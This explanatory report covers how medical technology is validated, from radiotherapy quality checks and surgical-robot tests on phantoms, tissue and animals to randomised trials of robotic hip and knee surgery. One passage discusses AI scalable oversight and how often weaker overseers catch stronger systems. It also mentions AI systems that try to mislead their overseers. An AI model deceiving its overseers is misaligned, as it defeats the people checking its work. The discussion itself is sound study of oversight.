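A hospital can measure carefully and still miss an error, as has happened in radiotherapy. The beam is invisible, and in intensity-modulated radiotherapy the machine changes the beam's shape and strength during treatment, so staff can't judge the dose by watching. Before treating a patient, staff have commonly run the plan on a measuring device and compared the measured dose with the planned one.

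*Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (Kry et al., 2014) compared these in-house checks with an independent test. Hospitals irradiated a head-and-neck phantom for an auditing centre in Houston, which checked whether it had received the right dose. Across 855 irradiations between 2003 and 2013, the hospitals' own checks caught only 2 to 18% of the failures, depending on how one interpreted the results. Individual methods caught between 3 and 54%. No pass mark caught most of the bad plans without also rejecting many good ones.

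A later audit in Australia and New Zealand found fewer failures but confirmed that plans can pass an in-house check and still fail an independent audit. Shaw, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy*, measured 782 plans on a phantom chest at 128 centres. Every plan had passed the centre's own check, but 60 were outside the auditors' tolerance. In 22 of these, staff had misaligned the phantom when matching it to its scan, a step that in-house checks typically leave out. Another 25 delivered too much or too little dose inside the target. About 44% of the failures passed on a repeat, in some cases after staff had corrected the alignment or changed the plan. A sensitivity to compare with Kry's can't be calculated from this audit, because it included no plans that the hospitals had rejected.

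Planted errors test an in-house check more clearly than comparison with a phantom, because the testers know exactly what they changed, whereas the phantom and the check could disagree simply because they measure different things. *A pathway away from measurement‐based patient‐specific QA* (Barnes, 2025) describes a study in which 17 centres checked 12 versions of a spine treatment plan without knowing which contained deliberate errors. Seven centres between them passed 17 plans that would have raised the dose to the spinal cord by more than 5%. Four centres passed six plans that would have raised it by more than 10%. Barnes also cites work suggesting that in-house measurements can detect important errors if hospitals set suitable tolerances. That is hard to reconcile with Kry and colleagues' finding on thresholds, and a hospital that relies on that work should test its own tolerances with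 planted errors.

Some of the failures seem to start in the hospital's calculations. In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019), researchers recalculated the dose for 339 phantom tests with their own models of the treatment machines. The recalculation was 12 times as sensitive as the hospitals' measurements at finding failed tests, without any new measurement of the beam. Neither method was good at finding modest errors.

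Phantom tests have limits too, because pass rates vary with the dose tolerance and the type of phantom. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 82% of 1,139 head-and-neck irradiations passed with a dose tolerance of 7%, but only 69% would have passed at 5%. In *Trends and Challenges*, which covers 402 tests at proton-therapy centres, 97% of brain phantoms passed but only 57% of liver phantoms did, although the brain phantoms had stricter criteria. Auditors can also test the phantoms themselves by introducing deliberate errors. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard‐Larkin and colleagues (2025) shifted the beam-shaping metal leaves by up to two millimetres and concluded that the Houston phantoms detect such errors accurately.

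An engineer validating a bone mill could borrow the method by shifting the registration on a plastic bone by a known amount, letting the robot mill the bone, and checking whether the usual measurements reveal the shift and the people who read them notice it. If a three-millimetre shift goes unnoticed, a year of clean results from the same measurements is very weak evidence that the robot is accurate.

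### When neither the action nor its result can be judged

For some decisions, testers have no good standard. Suppose a robot decided how much healthy tissue to remove around a tumour. Surgeons might disagree about the right amount, and a returning cancer could take years to appear. If it never returned, nobody could say whether a smaller cut would have done as well for that patient. Ethics can also rule out a standard, as Abramoff and colleagues discuss for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of babies born early. A level I standard would require a study that might leave some treatable babies untreated, so clinicians accept level II.

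AI researchers meet this difficulty far more often, for instance when a system produces a long argument or a large program that its users can't fully check. They call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. In one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either. In another, a weaker model that people trust checks a stronger one, which can then check a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had language models play four oversight games to estimate how well such a chain would work. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent on the Elo scale would expect to score about 91%. With the same gap between a system and its weaker overseer, oversight succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in debates, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer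 code.

Surgical robots are usually easier to check than general AI systems because testers can measure the result in the patient. Overseers of general AI systems often have no such later measurement, and they must also allow for a system that tries to mislead them, which is not a concern with a surgical waterjet. Surgery loses much of this advantage when the machine's main job is to choose, for example which tissue to remove around a tumour. Testers can then compare groups of patients to learn whether the machine's choices are better on average, but not whether any particular choice was right.

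## Testing on models, tissue and animals

To avoid putting patients at risk, testers usually try a surgical robot first in a simulator, then on artificial models at a bench, then on ex vivo tissue, and finally on live animals. (Researchers call any test in a living body, animal or human, in vivo.) Each stage is more realistic and more expensive than the last, so testers tend to run fewer trials as the results become more relevant to patients.

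| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which of many designs fail badly, including in situations too dangerous to stage | Anything the simulator gets wrong about tissue or the robot |
| Bench models | How accurately the real hardware works when testers vary the light, angle or position | The look and feel of real tissue |
| Ex vivo tissue | How the robot handles real tissue, which varies from one animal to the next | Breathing, blood flow and healing |
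| Live animals | How the robot copes with movement and bleeding, and whether the animal recovers | Human anatomy and disease, results after years, and uncommon failures |

For a bone mill, bench testing is a fairly good substitute for the operating room, because bone keeps its shape while the cutter works. Soft tissue stretches, slides and moves with each breath. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues point out in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022) that a plan made before the operation works for bone but isn't viable for soft tissue. The differences between the stages of testing therefore matter most for robots that handle soft tissue.

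On the bench, testers can change one condition at a time. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), for example, describes a policy for gripping artificial bowel, which the researchers first tested in conditions close to its training. They then tried sections of bowel it had not seen, much dimmer light, imitation fat that hid part of the view, and a slightly different camera angle. Of the policies tested, only the best went on to real pig bowel, for 15 trials with no further training. If it had gone straight to pig bowel and failed, the researchers would not have known whether the light, the camera angle or the tissue was the cause.

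### STAR and the joining of bowel

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitches two cut ends of bowel together. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) describes tests of an early version in open surgery, with the bowel held steady outside the body. A camera system tracked the tissue in 3D, software planned a line of stitches, and the robot sewed them under supervision. The researchers compared STAR with surgeons who operated by hand through keyholes or used a teleoperated robot. They measured how evenly the stitches were spaced, the pressure at which the join leaked, how often someone had to pull the needle out and try again, how long the job took, and how much the bowel narrowed.

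Shademan and colleagues concluded that STAR did better than the surgeons, both on ex vivo pig tissue and in living pigs. According to Medical Design Briefs, all four live pigs it operated on survived without complications. But GlobalSpec reports that STAR took 35 to 57 minutes, while open surgery by hand took eight. A person also watched every sub-step, and Saeidi and colleagues later reported that only 57.8% of the stitches needed no adjustment, so the good results came from the robot and its supervisor together.

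The 2022 version of STAR operated through keyhole incisions, so its instruments had little room, and the bowel moved as the animal breathed. One robot arm held the sewing tool and another held the camera. A neural network followed markers on the bowel to detect the pause between breaths. STAR then drew up two stitching plans, discarded any in which the tool would hit tissue, and let the operator choose. After each stitch it took a new image, and if the bowel had moved more than three millimetres, it prompted the operator to start a new plan. The operator also watched for missed stitches and repeated them after shifting the tool slightly.

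Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. STAR made five joins, and the surgeons made four by hand with keyhole instruments and four with a da Vinci. STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 0.44 for the da Vinci and 1.03 by hand. Its stitch spacing varied by 26% of the average, compared with 41% and 45%. Its stitch depth was no more consistent than the da Vinci's, and it was much slower, taking 55 minutes compared with the da Vinci's 32.

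The spacing result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers programmed STAR to place stitches three millimetres apart, but told the surgeons to sew as they would in a patient. The surgeons' stitches were closer together, averaging 2.3 millimetres apart by hand and 1.6 with the da Vinci. Closer stitches might seal the bowel just as well even if their spacing is slightly uneven. Saeidi and colleagues argue that consistent stitches help prevent leaks, which is plausible, but a pressure test is more direct evidence.

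STAR operated on four pigs, and a surgeon operated on a fifth for comparison. Researchers ran pressure tests on the pigs a week after surgery.

| Pig | Pressure the join withstood (psi; test stopped at 1.2) | Stitches | Corrections | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 0.23 | 24 | 4 | 60 |
| STAR 2 | 0.12 | 17 | 7 | 56 |
| STAR 3 | 1.2 | 24 | 11 | 66 |
| STAR 4 | 1.2 | 21 | 7 | 67 |
| Surgeon | 1.2 | 21 | 9 | 26 |

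Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. The table supports this for two of the four pigs. The joins in the other two gave way at a fifth and a tenth of the pressure that the surgeon's join withstood. With only one comparison animal, nobody can tell whether a surgeon's joins would sometimes fail at such low pressures too.

All four animals survived the week, and under the microscope their bowels had healed much like the comparison pig's. The two with the weakest joins gained weight, while the other two lost some. Leak pressure is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of an outcome that matters to the patient, and in these few animals it didn't reflect how well they were doing.

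STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial bowel, but only 66% in the pigs. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the drop to factors including differences in the animals' size, swollen tissue that didn't fit the tool's jaws, escaping gas and bending instruments. Some components worked almost as well in the pigs. The breathing detector was 92% accurate on the bench and 90% in pigs, while a simpler method fell from 76% to 58%.

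The researchers also made the robot less autonomous for the live operations. The operator fine-tuned its starting position, approved each firing of the needle and had fewer plans to choose from. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the robot and operator divided the work differently in the bench and animal tests. Anyone who cites both should say which test each number comes from.

People easily lose track of which test a result came from as they repeat it. Mir, Nishwa and Lee (2026), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, write that in living pigs STAR stitched more consistently than skilled surgeons. The consistency measurements came from artificial bowel, partly because they can't be taken in an animal after a week of healing. Saeidi and colleagues encouraged the mistake by writing in their summary that the live tests replicated the bench result.

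### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

STAR follows a plan built from rules and markers, although it uses neural networks to interpret camera images. SRT-H, which has two models, learned its movements from demonstrations. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* explains that every three seconds, the higher-level model takes the five latest images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) and outputs the next task in words, a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction.

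If the flag is off, the lower-level model receives the task as its instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. If the flag is on, it receives the correction instead, such as moving the right arm to the right. The model combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's two wrists, and generates about two seconds of arm movement. The robot pauses when a person has to load a clip or change a tool.

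To teach it when to use the flag, Kim and colleagues collected roughly 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. People performed the task normally in some demonstrations, and in the rest they deliberately caused a problem, such as a missed grasp, and then showed the robot how to recover.

The researchers then ran SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed all 17 steps of the clipping and cutting stage on all eight, with help only for clips and tool changes. It corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

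The higher-level model was right about the next step 97% of the time and about the flag 95% of the time, but about which correction to make only 70% of the time. The robot succeeded anyway, probably because it looked again three seconds later and could try something else.

SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though it moved less and more smoothly. The researchers altered the instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measured movement and time but not whether the clips would have held.

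The researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added a dye that looked like blood, and it still worked. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, calls the result a proof of concept in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. That seems about right, because dye changes how the tissue looks, but a bleeding vessel also keeps filling the view and forces the surgeon to respond.

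To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kim and colleagues ran ablations, repeating the test with one component removed or replaced. They tried SRT-H without corrective instructions, without wrist cameras, without a later round of training for the higher-level model, and with a single model in place of the two. They concluded that splitting the work between two models helps the robot recover better from its mistakes.

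Without wrist cameras, the robot succeeded in seven of nine attempts at individual tasks. It failed once at placing the third clip and once at cutting the duct. The result is useful in planning for equipment faults, because blood or fog can cover a camera during surgery. However, the version tested had been trained without wrist cameras, so a robot that relied on them and lost one during an operation might do worse.

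### How much eight successes prove

Eight out of eight sounds like a failure rate of zero, but a robot that fails fairly often can have a lucky run. Suppose SRT-H fails on a fraction *p* of gallbladders, and that one failure makes the next no more or less likely. Its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁸. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives comes from

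(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

SRT-H's eight successes on eight gallbladders are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, the exact binomial bound at one-sided 95% confidence. SRT-H may fail less often than that, but eight gallbladders are too few to show it. Twenty successes out of twenty would lower the bound to 14%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 successes without a failure. This is one reason testers can't settle the question of rare harms before release.

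The bound also applies only to gallbladders like the eight tested. No number of successes on normal organs would show how the robot handles abnormal ones, which its training data left out.

Long procedures make high reliability harder to reach because every step has to succeed. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 17 succeed about 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). To complete 99% of procedures, the robot would need each step to succeed about 99.94% of the time. A robot with 99% reliability per step would have about a one-in-four chance of operating on eight gallbladders without a failure, so the experiment was too small to distinguish it from a much better one.

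Counting each of SRT-H's steps as a separate test doesn't tighten the bound on the failure rate for the whole procedure. SRT-H completed 17 steps on each of eight organs, or 136 steps in all, which gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate for a single step. Over 17 steps, a 2.2% failure rate compounds to 31%, the same bound as counting eight whole procedures. Counting steps may even mislead, because steps on the same organ aren't independent; an awkwardly placed duct makes every clip harder.

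Self-correction lowers the failure rate. If a step goes wrong one time in ten and the robot recovers nine times out of ten, the step ends in failure only 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues expect any learned robot to make mistakes, so they designed SRT-H to recover from small ones, such as a missed grasp. But no later instruction can undo a cut through the wrong tube.

At six corrections per procedure, the robot needed correcting roughly 48 times across the eight gallbladders. Testers could learn more from those corrections than from the eight successes. For each one, they could ask what would have happened if the flag had stayed off and how close the instrument came to causing irreparable damage.

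### Success on the bench, failure on tissue

The eight gallbladders were new to SRT-H, but they were still pig gallbladders in a familiar setting. A policy can do far worse when the kind of tissue changes. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a research version of the da Vinci to pick up a surgical needle. People demonstrated the task on a suture pad, a block of artificial skin for practising stitches. The researchers then tested each policy 20 times on the pad, 20 on pig liver and gallbladder, and 20 on chicken breast with fake blood.

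The table gives the number of successes for two of the models. ACT is a standard model for learning from demonstrations, and GR00T-H had already trained on a large collection of surgical robot data.

| Model and training | Suture pad | Pig tissue | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, 500 pad demonstrations | 17/20 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| ACT, 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
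| ACT, 500 pad demonstrations and 500 surgical videos | 17/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H, 500 pad demonstrations | 19/20 | 8/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H, 1,000 pad demonstrations | 18/20 | 5/20 | 4/20 |
| GR00T-H, 500 pad demonstrations and 500 surgical videos | 17/20 | 10/20 | 7/20 |

The second row shows the starkest difference. A manufacturer that tested this policy only on the pad would have reported 95% success, but on pig tissue the policy never picked up the needle. Twenty trials were enough to show this. By the same kind of calculation as before, the policy's true success rate is at least 78% on the pad and at most 14% on pig tissue. Small experiments on the right material are good at exposing frequent failures, though they are poor at ruling out uncommon ones.

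When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of demonstrations on the pad, all three models they tested did worse on pig tissue. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but their explanation that the policies became more specialised to the pad is reasonable.

Training on videos of real operations improved the policies considerably. The videos included no data on how the instruments moved, so the researchers estimated the movements from the images. Most of the improvement disappeared when they kept the videos but blanked out the estimates, so the policies had learned from the movements as well as from the sight of real tissue.

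The pattern was similar for cutting a clipped tube beside the gallbladder. ACT succeeded 16 times out of 20 on an artificial gallbladder but only three times on normal pig tissue. With surgical videos added, it succeeded 14 times on normal pig tissue and ten times on abnormal organs, in which the two tubes had swapped places or weren't fully exposed. Policies trained only on artificial models sometimes targeted the wrong tube, which in a patient could mean cutting a duct that should stay intact.

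### Testing inside a learned simulator

Real trials are slow because someone has to reset the robot and the tissue each time. Conventional simulators use stiffness and other tissue properties, which engineers have to specify, to calculate how tissue moves. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) instead used a learned simulator, a video-generating model further trained on recordings of a surgical robot.

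The test starts with one real image from the endoscope. The policy chooses its next movements, and the simulator predicts the next 12 video frames. The policy then responds to the last of those frames, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. A separate model labels the finished video as a success or a failure. Its labels agreed with those of human raters about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

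Zbinden and colleagues compared the simulator with a real robot on four tasks with a suture pad. They tested three policies at two stages of training, running each version ten times per task. When people judged the videos, success rates in the simulator correlated with the real ones at 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was weaker for passing the needle from one gripper to the other (0.47) than for tying a knot (0.84).

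The simulator also overestimated the policies' success rates, by 14 percentage points on average. In some of its videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. The excess rose to about 33 points when the researchers trained the simulator only on successful recordings, which gave it few examples of a needle slipping to reproduce.

The version of SRT-H without wrist cameras succeeded in eight of nine attempts in the simulator and seven of nine on the real robot. Nine attempts are too few to show that the simulator matches the robot. The gallbladder recordings also contained successes and recoveries but no outright failures, the same kind of gap that had inflated the scores on the pad.

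A simulator with these properties is useful for discarding weak designs before anyone uses time and tissue to test them, but not for estimating how often a robot will fail in a patient. Zbinden and colleagues also regard real-world testing as the essential final step.

Other kinds of simulators have mixed records too. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found only seven that tested the same system both in simulation and in reality. In those seven, the real success rate ranged from 10 points above the simulated rate to 50 points below it. That range is too wide for a developer to correct a simulated score by subtracting a standard amount.

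### Learned robots in live animals

In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced tests of a learned system in a live pig (CUHK, 2025). The robot, trained mostly in simulation, held tissue out of the way, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The first two tasks are a surgical assistant's jobs, and they are a cautious place to start because a person can usually correct a mistake such as dropping gauze.

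In December 2025, MicroPort, a Chinese maker of medical devices, claimed that its robot had autonomously performed 88% of the steps in an operation on a pig. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the company divided up the operation and which steps people carried out. If the remaining 12% included deciding which vessel to cut, people made the most important decision.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026) describes its appendix operations in much more detail. A team in Seoul attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and trained a policy on the recorded movements. To choose the policy's design, they ran 31 candidates in a physics simulator, 16 times each. They stopped a run if an instrument strayed more than ten millimetres from the port where it entered the body.

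As a shortcut, developers often check how closely a policy's predicted movements match a surgeon's on recordings it hasn't seen. In this study, letting more of the vision model adapt to the task made the predictions more accurate but raised the share of simulated runs that broke the ten-millimetre limit from 6% to 69%. A moving robot has to continue from wherever its last error left it, whereas a prediction error on a recording doesn't affect what comes next.

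Counting only violations would also have misled the team, because a robot that does nothing never exceeds the limit. GR00T-H, the pretrained model in the needle experiments, had few violations but never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue. The team chose the design that most often reached and gripped the tissue without a violation, which it did in 13 of 16 runs. Because this design was the best of 31 candidates, luck probably raised its score somewhat, so the score needed to be confirmed elsewhere.

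They next used real robot arms to test the policy on a dead rabbit. It never broke the limit in 15 sessions, although it had done so in 19% of simulated runs. This simulator was therefore too pessimistic, unlike the learned one, which had been too optimistic. A separate component meant to recognise the phase of the operation was faulty in these sessions, typically jumping to the final phase within about ten seconds. For the live operations, the surgeon instead pressed a key to tell the policy which phase it was in.

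The team then retrained the policy on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits and tested it on four others. The surgeon positioned the instruments and handed over control. In three animals, the policy gripped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electrically heated instrument in 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon indicated each phase of the task and could take over at any time. This shared autonomy depended on the surgeon, with whom the automatic phase detector agreed only about a quarter of the time. In an earlier simulation, the policy's success rate fell from 81% to 25% when a similar detector supplied the phases.

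In the fourth rabbit, the team handed over one arm with its joints close to their limits. A safety mechanism stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

The researchers attribute the failure in the fourth rabbit to the arm's controller, not the policy. That helps in deciding what to repair, but a hospital would use the whole system, which completed three operations out of four. One failure in four is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%. Leaving out the fourth rabbit would lower that only to 63%, so which component failed makes little difference to how much the experiment proves. The arm halted before it touched any tissue, which is a good sign but only a single observation.

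## Testing on patients

Animal experiments can't show whether a patient will walk with less pain or need a second operation ten years later. To learn that, researchers have to test the robot on patients, usually comparing the results with those of the operation surgeons already perform.

New drugs pass through fixed phases of testing, but for a long time new operations had nothing similar. In 2009, a group of surgeons and researchers proposed the IDEAL framework, named after its five stages. At the idea stage, a surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients. During development, a few surgeons refine the technique and report every case, including failures. During exploration, more surgeons adopt it, measure how long it takes to learn and agree on what a fair trial would compare. Assessment is usually a randomised trial against the current standard. In the long-term study stage, researchers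 follow patients for years to find late or rare harms.

Hospitals have sometimes adopted surgical robots before the assessment stage. In *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) noted that robotic hip replacement was already common in Europe, although they knew of no prospective study showing that it gave patients better results.

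A manufacturer can release several versions of a robot's software before a trial publishes its results. RACER-Knee, a British trial of a knee robot, recruited patients from December 2021 to December 2023 and published its one-year results in August 2026. Manufacturers can therefore object that the robot has changed since it was tested. The objection has some merit when an update changes how the robot plans or cuts. But it could be used to exempt any product from testing, so a manufacturer who raises it should be able to say which change would have altered the result.

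### Choices in designing a trial

Researchers first need a comparator, the treatment against which they judge the robot. The comparison is fairest when they assign patients to the robot or the comparator at random. They can spend less by using the robot on every patient and comparing the results with published figures for ordinary surgery, but those figures come from other surgeons, who may have had harder cases.

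Researchers must also decide what would count as success. A superiority trial tests whether the new treatment is better than the old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin, which makes sense if the new treatment has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects. Researchers must set the margin in advance, because almost any treatment would pass if the margin were wide enough.

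Patients can be blinded to whether a robot operated on them, although their surgeons can't be. *RACER-Knee Trial* (Vaishya, 2026) reports that surgeons made sham incisions on the shins of patients who had conventional surgery, to match the marks left by the robot's tracking pins. All patients had the same CT scan, and the researchers masked the operation notes. These measures are worthwhile when the endpoint is a patient's own account of a joint, because patients who know that a robot operated on them may expect to feel better.

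Researchers often have to choose between a surrogate endpoint, such as an implant's alignment, and an outcome patients care about. A surrogate needs less time and fewer patients, but researchers who choose one should say beforehand how large an improvement would matter. In *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip*, a review of randomised trials, Ruangsomboon, Ruangsomboon and colleagues (2024) treated a difference in leg length as important if it was at least one centimetre, and a difference in the angle of the implant's stem as important if it was at least five degrees.

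Some robotic operations have to be finished by hand. The usual rule is to keep those patients in the robot's group, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. HealthDay (2026) reports that RACER-Knee did this. Otherwise, a trial would compare only the operations the robot completed with all the conventional ones, including the difficult cases. This method also shows what happens to everyone booked for the robot, which is what a patient considering robotic surgery needs to know.

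The last choice is how to handle the learning curve. A surgeon who has done the standard operation hundreds of times may have done the robotic one only twice. RACER-Knee therefore used only surgeons experienced with its robot. In the US knee trial of TSolution One, none of the eight surgeons had used the machine on a patient's knee before, though they had trained on cadavers (Stulberg and Zadzilka 2021, *Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty*). The trial had 115 patients, or about 14 per surgeon, so the surgeons were still learning during a good part of it.

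Medical Dialogues' *Active robotics for TKA* reports that after 10 to 12 cases, these surgeons took about a quarter less time than in their first three. Alignment and complications did not differ between the earlier and later cases. A trial that includes beginners is more useful to a hospital about to buy its first robot than one with only experienced surgeons, which shows what the robot can eventually do.

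### The ROBODOC hip trial

In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thighbone and fits a metal stem into it. The stem carries a ball, which sits in an artificial cup in the pelvis. The ROBODOC robot milled the cavity for the stem from a plan made on a computer. Its supporters expected a closer fit to give patients a better hip.

Honl and colleagues randomly assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to surgery by hand. Two surgeons at one German hospital treated the patients, whose average age was about 71. Both groups received the same type of stem. The researchers examined and X-rayed the patients after three, six, 12 and 24 months.

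In 13 of the 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeon had to finish by hand. The table compares the other 61 patients with those who had conventional surgery.

| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of operation | 107 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Average difference in leg length | 1.8 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Average angle between stem and thighbone | 0.34° | 0.84° |
| Patients whose hip dislocated | 11 of 61 (18%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
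| Patients reoperated on for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp | 8 of 61 (13%) | 0 of 78 |

The last figure for conventional surgery leaves out two patients who had another operation because of infection.

The robot was better on both measures of precision, but its patients' hips dislocated more than four times as often. The published p-value for this difference, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally likely to cause dislocation, is below 0.001. An exact test on the counts in the table gives about 0.008, which is weaker evidence, but the difference is still hard to attribute to chance.

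In every reoperation, the surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle at the side of the hip that steadies the pelvis during walking. Honl and colleagues believed muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. Surgeons couldn't have found this damage by measuring the stem on X-rays, because it was in the soft tissue beside the bone. A manufacturer that validated only the robot's alignment would have had excellent results and missed the main harm.

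The results also depended on when patients were assessed. The robot group scored better on one scale of hip function at six months and on two at 12 months, but by 24 months the groups did not differ on any of the three scales used. If the trial had ended after a year and been judged on function scores, the robot could have appeared successful.

The extra precision probably also mattered little to patients. The groups differed by just under eight millimetres in leg length and half a degree in the angle of the stem. Both differences are smaller than the thresholds that Ruangsomboon and colleagues later set for a difference that matters to patients.

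### The patients whose robotic operation was abandoned

Honl and colleagues' figures for dislocations and reoperations leave out the 13 patients whose operations the surgeons finished by hand. Ruangsomboon and colleagues therefore rated the trial at high risk of bias, since more than a tenth of the data was missing, nearly all of it from one group.

The finding on dislocation holds even when the 13 omitted patients are counted. If none of them had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 patients assigned to the robot would still be 15%, about four times the rate after conventional surgery. The finding on precision also holds, but it is weaker. If the 13 had legs as unequal as the average patient in the conventional group, the average difference in leg length for everyone assigned to the robot would rise from 1.8 to 3.2 millimetres.

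Abandoned robotic operations also matter in their own right, because a failure rate of 18% means that a hospital must keep manual instruments ready and its surgeons must stay in practice. ROBODOC's successor did better in the US knee trial, where surgeons had to do some or all of the robot's work in eight of 115 operations (7%). In three of these, the robot did no cutting because someone accidentally shut it off or because it could not confirm that it had room to work. In the other five, the robot milled the thighbone and the surgeon cut the shinbone by hand, in two cases after the robot had partly milled it.

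Stulberg and Zadzilka present it as a safety measure that the robot does not proceed without enough room. That's reasonable, since a robot that never stopped might be less safe than one that stops in 7% of operations. A trial should therefore report how often operations were abandoned, why each one was, and how the patient did afterwards.

### Later hip trials

The main reply to Honl and colleagues is that other trials didn't find the same harm. Ruangsomboon and colleagues combined eight reports of randomised hip trials, seven of which used ROBODOC, covering 1,014 patients. They found no significant difference in major complications, further surgery or patients' own ratings of pain and function. Robotic surgery made leg lengths more equal by about four millimetres, again below their threshold.

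This reply is weaker than it sounds. The risk of a major complication with the robot was 0.78 times the risk with conventional surgery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 2.74. The robot might therefore prevent most major complications or nearly triple them. For the risk of needing further surgery, the interval ran from 0.08 to 22.74, a range that includes almost any plausible effect. The trials were too small to show whether the two methods are equally safe.

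Another, more specific reply is that the surgical technique caused the damage. Honl and colleagues' surgeons reached the joint from the front and side, close to the gluteus medius. In the other ROBODOC reports that specify a route, surgeons went in from behind. If making room for the robot beside that muscle caused the damage, a different route might avoid it. This is plausible, but no trial tested it by assigning patients to different routes.

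Another suspected cause of injury was the holder that clamps the leg during robotic surgery, which forces the hip into an extreme position. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* compared how 25 patients who had robotic surgery, 25 who had conventional surgery and 40 healthy volunteers walked. Six months after surgery, neither group of patients walked normally, and both had lost about the same amount of sideways movement at the hip. This is mildly reassuring, but 25 robotic surgery patients are too few to rule out an injury that affects one person in eight.

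Two of the reports followed earlier trial patients for about 11 and 14 years. A long-term ROBODOC study listed by Veeva, for example, was open only to people from the original US trials. This preserves the original comparison, but every patient who dies or loses touch makes it less reliable. Ruangsomboon and colleagues rated the 14-year report at high risk of bias because so many patients were missing.

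### More precise knees

Knee trials test the link between precision and outcome with more patients. The best recent one is RACER-Knee, a randomised trial that the ISRCTN registry's *A comparison of standard versus robotic total knee replacement* (2020) describes as equivalent to the third phase of IDEAL. It can show whether placing the implant more accurately helps the patient. But it tested Stryker's Mako, whose tool the surgeon controls, so it can't show whether a robot that cuts alone is safe.

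*Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* (University of Warwick, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 339 patients at ten UK hospitals. Its endpoint was the Forgotten Joint Score, which measures how aware people are of an artificial joint in daily life. According to Vaishya, the average score after a year was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 12 points. After adjustment, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.5 points worse with the robot to 4.5 points better, which excluded a 12-point benefit.

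The robot was still more precise. The leg's alignment differed from the plan by an average of 2.0 degrees with it and 2.8 degrees without it. Robotic operations took about ten minutes longer and cost around £950 more. Sixteen patients in each group had serious adverse events.

One explanation is that surgeons don't know exactly where a knee implant should go. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, said that the ideal position must be better understood before patients can benefit from the robot's precision. RACER-Knee let each surgeon choose an alignment strategy. In the TSolution One trial, surgeons aimed for a straight line from hip to ankle in 75 patients and tried to restore the knee's natural alignment in 40. If a surgeon chooses the worse target for a given patient, a more accurate robot will only reach that target more reliably.

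Another explanation is that bone cuts are only part of the operation. Stulberg and Zadzilka point out that TSolution One gives no information about ligament tension. After the robot finishes, the surgeon still has to balance the ligaments by hand, and a poorly balanced knee can be painful or unstable even if the cuts are accurate.

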